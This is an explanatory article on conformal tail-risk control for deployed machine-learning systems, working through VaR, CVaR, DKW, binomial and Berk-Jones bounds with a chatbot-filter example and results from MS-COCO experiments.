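# Conformal Tail-Risk Control for Deployed Machine-Learning Systems: What the Guarantees Cover

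## What does it mean to control the tail risk of a deployed model?

Conformal tail-risk control is a group of statistical methods for limiting the harm a machine-learning system does in its worst cases. The user chooses how much harm to tolerate, collects past cases in which the harm is known, and uses them to compute how cautiously the system must run. Most versions work with a model of any size or design without changing it, and none assumes a particular distribution for the data. The methods suit systems whose outputs are nearly always harmless but occasionally very bad, such as a chatbot that sometimes produces abuse.

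The methods use conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s, to derive a safe setting from past cases. They take their measures of the tail, the small share of cases with the largest losses, from financial mathematics.

### A filter with one threshold

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and a second model gives each draft answer a risk score. The company withholds every answer that scores above a threshold, λ. Lowering λ makes the system more cautious, since fewer answers get through. Human raters grade a sample of the draft answers for harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst on the scale. The loss for each answer is its harm grade if it passes the filter and 0 if the company withholds it.

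Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study a filter much like this one in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. For each prompt, they draw several answers and keep those with an automatic toxicity score below λ. The loss is the worst human rating among the remaining answers. If none remains, the model declines to reply and the loss is 0. Automatic scores are cheap and available for every answer, while human ratings are available only for the answers that somebody paid to have rated. The two can disagree, and the scale of the automatic score has no fixed meaning. Chen, Shen and colleagues give the example of text with a toxicity score of 0.85, which might be unacceptable in a workplace but acceptable in historical research. The automatic scores alone are therefore not enough to determine the right λ.

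The rated sample is the calibration set, which consists of n past cases with known losses, kept apart from the training data. The company needs only one rating per case to know its filter's loss at every threshold λ, because the loss equals the rating if the answer passes the filter and 0 if it does not. The company can therefore calculate the losses for the whole sample at each threshold before choosing one.

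Exchangeability connects the sample to future cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite archive. Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. If two yes-or-no outcomes differ with probability 3/4, with each order equally likely, and agree with probability 1/4, the pair is exchangeable even though the first outcome carries information about the second. For the filter, the assumption means that the next case could as well have been one of the calibration cases. The methods are distribution-free in the sense that the losses may have any distribution, provided the old cases and the new one are interchangeable.

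### From conformal prediction to conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used form of conformal prediction, turns a model's single guess into a set of possible answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) illustrates it with an image classifier and about 500 labelled images that the classifier has never seen. For each image, the user computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave the true label, so the score is high when the model is badly wrong. For a 10% error rate, the user sorts the 500 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 451st, since 501 × 0.9 rounds up to 451. For a new image, the user outputs every label whose score is no higher than that value. Under exchangeability, the score of the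 new image's true label is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 451/501, just over 90%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

A missing label is an all-or-nothing error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the argument to losses of any size up to a ceiling B, which is 1 on the scale used here. They require that the loss of a case can only fall, or stay where it is, as the system becomes more cautious. The procedure then runs as follows:

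1. For a candidate threshold λ, add up the losses L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) that the n calibration cases have at that threshold.
2. Add B, as if one further case had turned out as badly as possible.
3. Divide by n + 1.
4. Take the least cautious λ for which the result is no higher than the target level α:

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If no threshold passes, the user falls back on the most cautious setting, which must meet the target by design. For example, a filter that withholds everything meets it because its loss is 0.

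B stands in for the next case's loss, which is still unknown. Suppose the user did know that loss, and chose the least cautious threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases was at most α. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is that average, which is at most α. In practice the user substitutes B, which is at least as large as the unknown loss, so the resulting threshold is at least as cautious. More caution never raises the loss, so the next case's expected loss is still at most α.

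For example, ten calibration cases might have eight losses of 0, one of 0.2 and one of 1 at some threshold. Their mean loss is 0.12, but the correction raises the figure compared with α to (1.2 + 1)/11 = 0.2. A company with a target of 0.15 therefore has to reject this threshold, even though its sample mean is below the target. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise. With 500 images and α = 0.1, the rule allows at most 49 misses, which leaves the same 451 images covered.

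The correction shrinks with more data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and under mild further conditions, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target. They also tested the rule on outlining gut polyps in medical images, where the loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the system missed. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The loss was therefore above 0.1 on many individual splits. This is consistent with the theorem because its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn.

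The condition that loss must never rise as the threshold becomes stricter rules out some natural targets, such as the share of harmful answers among those the company releases. If the company releases ten answers, two of them harmful, and a stricter threshold removes three harmless ones, that share rises from 20% to 29%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the rule can fail almost completely for such losses, with an expected loss as close to B as one likes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) recovers a guarantee for them, but only with an added margin. The margin depends on how stable the procedure is, meaning how far the risk shifts when one case enters or leaves the calibration set.

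### Measures of the tail

The discussion so far concerns the expected loss, which can hide a rare but severe harm. In the ten-loss example, eight harmless cases, one slight harm and one disaster have the same mean loss as ten cases with a loss of 0.12 each. Few people would call the two situations equally safe if the disaster were a missed tumour or an answer that encourages suicide.

Finance has long used two measures that describe the upper end of the distribution instead. Both need a tail level β, which marks where the tail begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common choices. For ten cases, 0.8 is more convenient because the tail is then the worst two.

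Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed in at least a fraction β of cases. For the ten losses it is 0, because eight of the ten are 0. The size of the losses in the worst 20% does not affect it, so VaR would still be 0 if both tail losses were 1. VaR also lacks subadditivity, which means that the VaR of a total loss can be greater than the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose two independent components each fail with probability 0.15, and each failure causes a loss of 1. Each component has a VaR of 0 at β = 0.8, since it works in 85% of cases. Both work at once in only 72% of cases, so the VaR of their total loss is 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev include this defect among their reasons for preferring the other measure.

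Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall in finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of cases. For the ten losses it is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. It is never lower than VaR at the same β, and it rises when any loss in the tail gets worse. For the two components it is 0.75 each and about 1.11 together, less than the sum. But CVaR is still an average, so losses of 0.2 and 1 give the same value as two losses of 0.6. It also excludes harm below the tail. If the eight harmless cases each had a loss of 0.2, CVaR would remain at 0.6 while the mean rose to 0.28.

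These measures are all weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) covers all risk measures of this kind, which Chen and colleagues call distortion risk measures. The quantile at p is the smallest value that the loss does not exceed in a fraction p of cases, so VaR is the quantile at β. A weighting function, which is never negative and integrates to 1, sets each quantile's weight. Another measure in this family, the VaR interval, averages VaR over a range of levels and is meant for users who are unsure where the tail should begin.

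| Measure | Weight on the quantile at p | Value for the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 for every p | 0.12 |
| VaR, β = 0.8 | All the weight at p = 0.8 | 0 |
| VaR interval, 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 between 0.7 and 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, β = 0.8 | 5 above 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.6 |

The same set of outcomes produces risk values ranging from 0 to 0.6. A statement that a system's risk is below 0.15 therefore means little unless we know which risk measure it uses and, for VaR and CVaR, the tail level.

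### CVaR as a minimum

CVaR is harder to control than the mean because it is not a sum of separate contributions from the cases. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, point out that a change in one large loss can alter both the place where the tail begins and the set of cases that fall into it. They get round this with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced for choosing investment portfolios:

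CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / (1 − β) }

Here L is the loss, t is a trial value for where the tail starts, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or 0 if it does not. E is the expected value, which for a finite list of losses is their average.

With the ten losses and β = 0.8, dividing by 10 and by 0.2 is the same as multiplying the summed excesses by 0.5. At t = 0 the excesses are 0.2 and 1, so the expression is 0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. At t = 0.2 only the largest loss exceeds t, by 0.8, and the expression is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. It is 0.75 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = −0.1. The minimum is 0.6, as expected, and every t from 0 to 0.2 attains it. The left end of that range, 0, is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the left end of the minimising range is always the VaR, so one minimisation gives both measures.

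Their proof assumes a loss distribution without jumps, but the distribution of ten listed losses consists entirely of jumps. They covered discrete losses in a subsequent paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The difference matters in practice because a common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. In the example, VaR is 0 and all ten losses are at or above it, so the shorthand gives the overall mean, 0.12, instead of the tail average. The formula also works when the tail includes only part of a case. At β = 0.85, the worst 15% is one and a half cases, so the loss of 1 counts fully and the loss of 0.2 counts half, which gives 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Setting t = 0.2 in the formula gives the same number.

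The formula is useful for conformal methods because it becomes an ordinary average over cases once t is fixed. CVaR is the minimum of this average over t, so the average is never below CVaR, whatever t the user picks. A poor choice of t makes the bound loose but still valid.

### How the methods developed

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, and Papadopoulos and colleagues described the split version in 2002. For a long time, the only error it controlled was a prediction set missing the true answer. In 2021, Bates and colleagues introduced risk-controlling prediction sets, which keep the expected value of a more general loss below α with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. Learn then Test, from the same year and an overlapping group, dropped the requirement that the loss fall as the threshold becomes more cautious. It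 tests each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests, which usually loosens the bounds. Conformal risk control returned to a guarantee that holds on average, which needs far less data to get equally close to the target.

All three methods were designed to control the mean loss, but they need little change to control VaR. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that the β-quantile of the loss is at most α exactly when the loss exceeds α in no more than a fraction 1 − β of cases. Counting each such excess as a loss of 1 and controlling the average therefore controls VaR. They had no similar reformulation for CVaR and said it was unclear whether their kind of guarantee could cover it. Snell and colleagues instead bounded the whole loss distribution with high probability, then derived a bound for any quantile-weighted measure. The 2025 paper on language models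 tightened such bounds, and its 2026 successor dealt with cases that arrive one at a time under changing conditions.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, gave what they call a partial answer to the open question. They fix t in advance, using data other than the calibration set, and replace each loss L with t + (L − t)₊/(1 − β). The transformed loss still falls as caution rises, so conformal risk control applies to it directly, with the ceiling B transformed in the same way. For the ten losses, with β = 0.8 and t = 0.2, the transformed losses add up to 6 and the transformed ceiling is 4.2. The number to compare with α is (6 + 4.2)/11, or about 0.93, while the CVaR of the sample itself is 0.6. No other t would give a lower number to compare with α. With a hundred cases in the same proportions, that number would be 0.64.

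## How does a sample of past cases yield an upper bound on the tail?

The CVaR of a calibration set describes only the cases in that set. A second set from the same source would give a different value, so a guarantee about future cases has to allow for a sample with unusually low losses. The guarantee of Yeh and colleagues holds only on average over calibration sets. Quantile Risk Control, by Snell and colleagues, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the bound falls below the true risk is at most 5%.

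Reviewers of a chatbot filter might score the loss in each case as 0 for no harm, 0.5 for serious harm or 1 for a catastrophe. Suppose that at the current threshold, 980 of 1,000 reviewed cases have a loss of 0, 20 have a loss of 0.5 and none has a loss of 1. At β = 0.9, the tail is the worst 100 cases, 20 serious and 80 harmless, so the sample CVaR is 20 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.10. The true CVaR could be higher, and how much higher depends on what the 1,000 cases rule out.

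### The worst distribution that the sample allows

The distribution function F(x) is the share of all cases, past and future, with a loss of at most x. Nobody knows F, but a sample puts limits on it. Quantile Risk Control works as follows:

1. Sort the n calibration losses from the smallest, X₍₁₎, to the largest, X₍ₙ₎.
2. Find numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F(X₍ᵢ₎) is at least bᵢ for every i at once.
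3. Build the worst distribution that these limits permit. It puts probability b₁ on the smallest loss, bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁ on each later one, and everything left over, 1 − bₙ, on the maximum loss of the scale.
4. Compute the chosen risk measure for this distribution and report the result as the upper bound.

The numbers bᵢ depend on n, i and δ but not on the losses, so the user can compute them before seeing any data, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. This is possible because, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, F(X₍₁₎), …, F(X₍ₙ₎) behave like n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted by size. Ties among the losses can only make these values larger. The argument requires independence, a stronger assumption than the exchangeability behind conformal risk control.

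Step 3 uses the worst case for the gaps between observed losses. F might rise anywhere between two neighbouring losses, so the worst-case distribution puts the whole rise at the larger one. Its distribution function, G, is a staircase that lies on or below F everywhere, and the user computes every bound from this envelope.

A lower bound on the distribution function is an upper bound on the risk because the two run in opposite directions. If G is below F, fewer cases have small losses under G, and one has to go further up the scale before a share p of cases is covered. Every quantile of G is then at least as large as the same quantile of F. Any average of quantiles with non-negative weights inherits this, including the mean, VaR and CVaR. For CVaR on a scale from 0 to 1, the relation also follows from a formula:

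CVaR = 1 − (1 / (1 − β)) × ∫₀¹ (G(x) − β)₊ dx

The integral is the area between the distribution function and a horizontal line at height β. Lowering the function shrinks the area and raises CVaR. In the sample of 1,000, the function is 0.98 for losses from 0 up to 0.5 and 1 for losses from 0.5 up. It exceeds β = 0.9 by 0.08 over the first half of the scale and by 0.10 over the second half, so the area is 0.09. CVaR is 1 − 0.09/0.1 = 0.10, as before.

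### A band of equal width

The simplest envelope comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which dates from 1956. It limits the largest gap between F and the distribution function of the sample. In its one-sided form, which holds for δ up to 0.5, F lies at most ε below the sample function at every point, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ln 20 is 2.996, and dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives ε = 0.0387. The bound on CVaR then takes a few lines:

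- At a loss of 0 the sample function is 0.98, so F(0) is at least 0.98 − 0.0387 = 0.9413.
- At 0.5 the sample function is 1, so F(0.5) is at least 0.9613.
- The worst distribution therefore puts 94.13% of cases at 0, 2% at 0.5 and 3.87% at 1.
- Its worst 10% consists of the 3.87% at 1, the 2% at 0.5 and another 4.13% at 0.
- CVaR is (0.0387 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.487.

The bound is nearly five times the sample value. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same inequality, applied to average performance, as moving an ε share of the probability to the worst possible value. In the running example, this means regrading about 39 of the 980 harmless cases as catastrophes, although the reviewers found none.

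At β = 0.99, the tail is 1% of cases, which is less than the 3.87% that the worst distribution places at 1. Every loss in the tail is therefore 1, the maximum, and so is the bound. The bound would be 1 even if all 1,000 observed losses were 0. With this many cases, the DKW bound on CVaR is uninformative for any β above 0.9613.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived the DKW bound on CVaR. Their upper bound was tighter than an older one by Brown in most of their tests. Its margin grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β) as the tail gets smaller, while Brown's grows only in proportion to the square root of that. The upper bound depends on the maximum possible loss but not the minimum. The 2019 paper stated that it did not depend on the maximum, an error Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk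 Errata*. If the company raised the maximum by grading a catastrophe as 10 and left the other two levels alone, the bound at β = 0.9 would rise from 0.487 to 3.97 without any change in the data. The chosen maximum therefore affects the bound even if no case has ever reached it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) applies the same bound to simulated robot runs.

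DKW allows the same error everywhere, although the actual error varies. The number of sample cases with a loss of at most x follows a binomial distribution, so the sample function at x has a standard deviation of √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, point out that this standard deviation is largest at the median and small in the tails. With 1,000 cases, it is 0.0158 where F is 0.5, 0.0044 where F is 0.98 and 0.001 where F is 0.999. The DKW band of 0.0387 therefore equals about 2.4 standard deviations at the median, almost 9 at 0.98 and 39 at 0.999. The largest gap between the sample function and F usually occurs near the middle of the distribution, so the middle determines the width of the band. A user who wants CVaR at β = 0.9 therefore gets a looser bound because of uncertainty about ordinary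 cases, which do not enter CVaR.

### Exact limits at fixed levels

The severity scale in the example has only three levels, so F has only two unknown values. The user therefore only needs to bound the share of cases with a loss of at least 0.5 and the share with a loss of 1. The Clopper-Pearson limit can be applied to each share. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standard tools for estimating probabilities from simulations. The upper limit is the largest true share at which a count no higher than the observed one would still have a given small probability, calculated from the exact binomial distribution. For instance, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports one violation among 261 certified configurations. The observed rate is 0.4%, and the upper limit is 2.1%.

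Two limits have to hold at once, so the user gives each an error probability of 0.025. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most 0.05.

- No case out of 1,000 had a loss of 1. If the true share is q, the probability of this is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.025 at q = 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) = 0.0037.
- Twenty cases had a loss of at least 0.5. A computer finds that 20 or fewer such cases have probability 0.025 when the true share is 0.0307.
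- The worst distribution therefore has 0.37% of cases at 1, 3.07% − 0.37% = 2.70% at 0.5 and the rest at 0.
- CVaR at β = 0.9 is (0.0037 × 1 + 0.0270 × 0.5) / 0.1, or about 0.17.

At β = 0.99, the tail contains the 0.37% at a loss of 1 and another 0.63% at a loss of 0.5, and the bound is about 0.68. The sample value is 0.5, so this bound is informative, unlike DKW's. The company would need nearly 29,000 reviewed cases, with the same proportions of losses, to bring the DKW bound at β = 0.9 down to 0.17.

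The improvement comes from using binomial limits, which adapt to the small variance in the tail, and from needing only two of them. Two are enough because the company fixed the loss scale before looking at the data. If losses could take any value between 0 and 1, no short list of levels would describe F completely. The company could still sort the losses into a few grades and round each one up to the top of its grade. The bound would remain valid, but it would include the amount added by rounding.

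### Limits on the ordered losses

Without fixed levels, the user can bound the ordered losses themselves. For VaR, one ordered loss is enough. The k-th smallest loss is a valid upper bound on VaR at β if the probability that at least k of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 fall below β is at most δ. For n = 1,000, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the smallest such k is 996. The 996th loss in the example is 0.5, so VaR is at most 0.5 with 95% confidence. DKW would need the 1,029th loss, but the sample has only 1,000, so its bound on VaR is the maximum loss, 1.

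Budde and colleagues show that an upper bound on a quantile such as VaR may never approach the true value, however large the sample, because quantiles can jump. No choice of bound avoids this problem. For example, suppose that exactly 99% of all cases had a loss of 0 on the severity scale and the rest had a loss of 0.5. VaR at β = 0.99 would be 0, but any sound lower bound on F(0) would stay slightly under 0.99, so the bound on VaR would be 0.5 or more. CVaR has no such jumps, and a DKW bound on it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

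CVaR depends on all the quantiles above β, so one ordered loss is not enough to bound it. Snell and colleagues extend the single-loss method by bounding VaR at 50 levels across the tail and dividing δ equally among them. They prefer an alternative that covers all the ordered losses together, based on a statistic that Berk and Jones published in 1979.

The Berk-Jones method uses the exact distribution of each ordered value. The i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 has a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, which is narrow near the ends and wide in the middle. The user sets bᵢ so that this number falls below it with a small probability s, the same for every i. Each limit is then equally likely to fail, although the limits lie at different distances from the expected values. The user calculates s from n and δ alone, choosing the value at which all n limits hold together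 with probability 1 − δ. In 1979 the tails of a beta distribution were hard to compute, so Berk and Jones also proposed an approximation. Moscovich and colleagues note that computers have since made it unnecessary.

The value of s is much larger than 0.00005, the result of dividing δ = 0.05 equally among 1,000 separate limits. Neighbouring ordered values rise and fall almost together, so their limits tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one fails is much less than the sum of their separate chances. *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands* (Weine, McPeek and Abney, 2021) gives an approximate formula for the two-sided version, which yields about 0.0011 for 1,000 cases. The one-sided value is close to this. With s = 0.0011, the share of cases with a loss of at least 0.5 is at most about 3.8%, and the share with a loss of 1 is at most about 0.7%. The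 bound on CVaR at β = 0.9 is about 0.22.

| Envelope for the 1,000 cases | Share at 0.5 or above | Share at 1 | CVaR, β = 0.9 | CVaR, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sample values) | 2% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| DKW | at most 5.87% | at most 3.87% | 0.487 | 1 |
| Berk-Jones (approximate) | at most 3.8% | at most 0.7% | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Two binomial limits | at most 3.07% | at most 0.37% | 0.17 | 0.68 |

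A company with a target of 0.2 at β = 0.9 could keep its threshold if it used the two binomial limits. It would have to tighten the filter or review more cases if it used either of the other envelopes.

*Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) finds that Berk-Jones intervals are substantially shorter than those of an equal-width band, such as DKW, where F is close to 0 or 1. At the median they are wider than DKW's: for 1,000 cases, the Berk-Jones margin is about 0.048 and the DKW margin is 0.039. DKW is also easier to use because its width comes from a one-line formula. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, build their main method for comparing model configurations on DKW and offer Berk-Jones as an alternative. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) traces the development of Berk-Jones from the 1979 test through Owen's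 1995 confidence bands to improved versions by Dümbgen and Wellner.

Snell and colleagues also introduce a truncated Berk-Jones method for tail measures. CVaR at β = 0.9 does not depend on the lower quantiles, so limits on the small losses use up part of δ without improving the bound. The truncated method drops every ordered loss too low to affect the quantile at β and recalculates s for the rest. With fewer limits to satisfy, s can be larger, which raises the envelope in the tail. A two-sided version also drops the highest losses, for users who only want an interval of VaR levels. The truncated envelope is still valid for the mean but very loose, because it has no limits on the small losses.

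### The MS-COCO experiment

The main test by Snell and colleagues uses MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs of objects from 80 categories. A neural network gives each category a score, and the system lists every category that scores at least λ. The loss gives equal weight to the share of the objects present that the list omits and the share of the absent categories that it includes. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers split 2,000 images at random into 500 for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They computed bounds at 500 thresholds, with δ = 0.05 shared among them, and picked the threshold with the lowest bound on the measure of interest. They set β = 0.9 for VaR and CVaR, and the VaR interval ran from 0.85 to 0.95.

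| Envelope | Mean | VaR | VaR interval | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW, level by level | – | 0.287 | 0.744 | 1.0 |
| One equal-width band | 0.142 | 0.287 | 0.581 | 0.971 |
| Single ordered losses | – | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.454 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.088 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.453 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | – | – | 0.182 | 0.419 |
| Lowest actual value on test images | 0.048 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.207 |

The best CVaR bound, 0.419, is about twice the actual value of 0.207. The equal-width methods do much worse because of the design. Sharing δ among 500 thresholds leaves 0.0001 for each, and with 500 images the DKW formula then gives a band of 0.096. The tail is only 0.1 wide, so the worst distribution the band allows puts 96% of the tail at the maximum loss. The method in the first row of the table applies DKW separately at 50 levels in the tail and divides δ by 50 again. This widens the band to 0.115,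 which is wider than the tail, so the bound is exactly 1. That result reflects both this way of using DKW and the inequality itself, although the single band's bound of 0.971 is hardly more useful.

A bound of 1.0 also can't be used to choose a threshold, because all 500 thresholds tie. The selected one had an actual CVaR of 0.5 in every trial, which is the loss of a system that lists either every category or none. The thresholds selected with Berk-Jones and its truncated form had nearly the same actual CVaR, 0.208 and 0.207, so the tighter of these two envelopes lowered the bound much more than it lowered the actual CVaR.

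A specialised bound can be tighter for a single measure known in advance. The single ordered loss gave the lowest bound on VaR, and a method designed only for the mean gave a bound of 0.055, compared with 0.088 for Berk-Jones. Truncation helped most where the measure depends on many extreme quantiles. Snell and colleagues found the same on a dataset of nursery-school applications, where the truncated method gave the lowest CVaR bound for each of two groups of families with different financial circumstances.

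### What the gap costs and what the envelope provides

In the MS-COCO experiment, a user with a CVaR target of 0.4 would typically have found no acceptable threshold, because even the lowest bound averaged 0.419. Yet the rejected system's actual CVaR would have been about half the target. The user could either collect more labelled images or accept a higher target.

When a threshold does pass, the gap makes the system more cautious than necessary. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, using 200 calibration images from MS-COCO, a CVaR target of 0.4 at β = 0.8 and a required confidence of 90%. The loss was the share of objects missing from the system's list of categories, so longer lists were safer. With truncated Berk-Jones, the test CVaR met the target in all 1,000 trials and was 0.325 below the target on average, with lists averaging 6.8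 categories. A newer method from the same paper met the target in 96% of trials with lists averaging 3.3 categories. Truncated Berk-Jones also produced outputs about twice as large as the newer method's on medical images of gut polyps and on emotion labels for Reddit comments.

Chen and colleagues have a chatbot draw new answers until one scores below the threshold, so a stricter threshold requires more draws, and therefore more computation, per prompt. In their tests, the DKW and Berk-Jones envelopes both controlled CVaR but needed more draws than a bound tailored to CVaR. The difference grew as β increased.

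Much of this caution arises because the envelope must lie below F at every loss simultaneously, while a failure at one point often leaves the average over the tail correctly bounded. Snell and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for a fixed threshold on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. The two-sided truncated envelope rose above the true distribution function somewhere in 4.1% of trials, close to the permitted 5%. The bound on the VaR interval was too low in only 0.2% of trials. The envelope was nearly as tight as δ allowed, so most of the caution came from using it to bound a single measure.

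In return, one envelope bounds every quantile-weighted measure at once. The two binomial limits in the running example imply that the mean loss is at most 0.017, that VaR is 0 at β = 0.9 and at most 0.5 at β = 0.99, and that CVaR is at most 0.17 and 0.68 at those levels. All five statements hold together with 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues stress that, with DKW, a user who wants several measures does not have to divide δ among them. The company can also choose the measure or the tail level after seeing the results, for instance when a regulator asks for a figure the company had not planned to report.

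A guarantee for a measure that wasn't used to choose the threshold is still valid, but choosing the threshold by that measure can give a lower one. On MS-COCO, choosing the threshold by the Berk-Jones bound on the mean gave upper bounds of 0.088 for the mean and 0.472 for CVaR. Choosing it by the bound on CVaR changed these to 0.107 and 0.453. The trade-off was larger on the Reddit comments, where the same switch lowered the CVaR bound from 0.700 to 0.570 but raised the mean bound from 0.147 to 0.241.

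## Do the tighter methods still give a finite-sample guarantee?

The Berk-Jones envelope is loose for CVaR mainly because it has to hold at every quantile at once. A method that bounds a single measure can use a smaller margin, and several groups have published such methods since 2025. Some of their guarantees hold at the actual size of the calibration set, and others hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. In the running example, 20 of the 1,000 reviewed cases have a loss of 0.5 and the rest have a loss of 0. At β = 0.9 the sample CVaR is 0.10, and the two binomial limits gave an upper bound of 0.17.

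### An estimate plus a margin

Chen and colleagues take the CVaR of the sample and add a margin for sampling error. The sample CVaR is an L-statistic, meaning a weighted sum of the ordered losses. The error of an L-statistic approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, which suggests the bound

sample CVaR + z × σ / √n

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. To find σ, the user raises every loss below the sample VaR to the VaR, takes the standard deviation of the resulting list and divides it by 1 − β. In the example VaR is 0, so the list stays as it is. Its standard deviation is 0.07, σ is 0.7, the margin is 1.645 × 0.7 / √1000 = 0.036, and the bound is 0.136.

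The algorithm printed in the February 2025 version of the paper uses a different formula for σ, which omits the losses. That formula is correct only for losses spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here it would give a margin of 0.009 and a bound of 0.109.

The user checks the thresholds in order, starting from the most cautious, and stops before the first one whose bound is above α. Choosing the threshold from the calibration data does not require a smaller δ at each threshold. The most cautious threshold on the list at which the true CVaR exceeds α depends on the population, not on the calibration set. The user can end up with too high a risk only if the bound at that one threshold is too low, and the probability of this is at most δ, however long the list. The argument comes from the 2021 work on risk-controlling prediction sets and requires a risk that never falls as the system becomes less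 cautious. Snell and colleagues had to split δ among 500 thresholds on MS-COCO because their loss there could rise or fall as the system became less cautious.

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues write that the method "provides finite-sample guarantees of risk control". Their Theorem 3.3 guarantees less, namely that the true CVaR is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ in the limit as n grows. It does not guarantee this for any finite n, such as 1,000. Shi and colleagues, who cite the ICML 2025 version, also describe the guarantee as asymptotic only.

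At a finite n, the upper bound can be too low if the sample contains no harm. If all 1,000 losses are 0, the standard deviation is also 0, so the method gives an upper bound of 0. But a filter that lets through a catastrophe in 0.1% of cases has a CVaR of 0.01, and 37% of its calibration sets would contain no catastrophe. The 95% bound is therefore too low for this filter 37% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the loss distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, so ties never occur. The running example breaks this assumption, as does any filter that withholds answers, because every withheld answer has a loss of exactly 0. This matters little in the example because VaR is 0, so the sample CVaR is ten times the mean loss, and the central limit theorem for averages allows ties. Therefore 0.136 is a reasonable approximation, but neither theorem guarantees it at n = 1,000.

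Chen and colleagues tested the method on language-model toxicity with 6,000 calibration prompts. The CVaR on held-out prompts, averaged over 15 random splits, was below the target. An average over 15 splits is not enough to check whether 95% of calibration sets give an acceptable threshold.

### Fixing the start of the tail

The method of Yeh and colleagues, which fixes t in advance and applies conformal risk control to the transformed loss, works for a wider family than CVaR. These are the optimized certainty equivalents, risk measures of the form

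R = min over t of { t + E[φ(L − t)] }

where φ is a convex function that never decreases, is 0 at 0 and has a slope there that equals 1 or jumps past it. Setting φ(x) = x gives the mean, and φ(x) = max(x, 0)/(1 − β) gives CVaR. Other choices give measures such as the entropic risk, which weights losses exponentially.

The earlier argument for CVaR works for every such φ, so the guarantee holds at the actual sample size n. It requires that the cases are exchangeable, the loss has a known upper bound, and the most cautious setting meets the target. It doesn't require continuity, so ties don't invalidate it.

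With t = 0 and β = 0.9, every loss in the example is multiplied by ten. The 20 serious cases contribute 5 each and the ceiling contributes 10, so the figure to compare with α is (100 + 10)/1001, or about 0.110. With t = 0.2, it would be 0.268. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing the t that works best on a separate set, and suggest using the training data. A model usually has lower losses on its training data than on new cases, so the chosen t may be too low, which would loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

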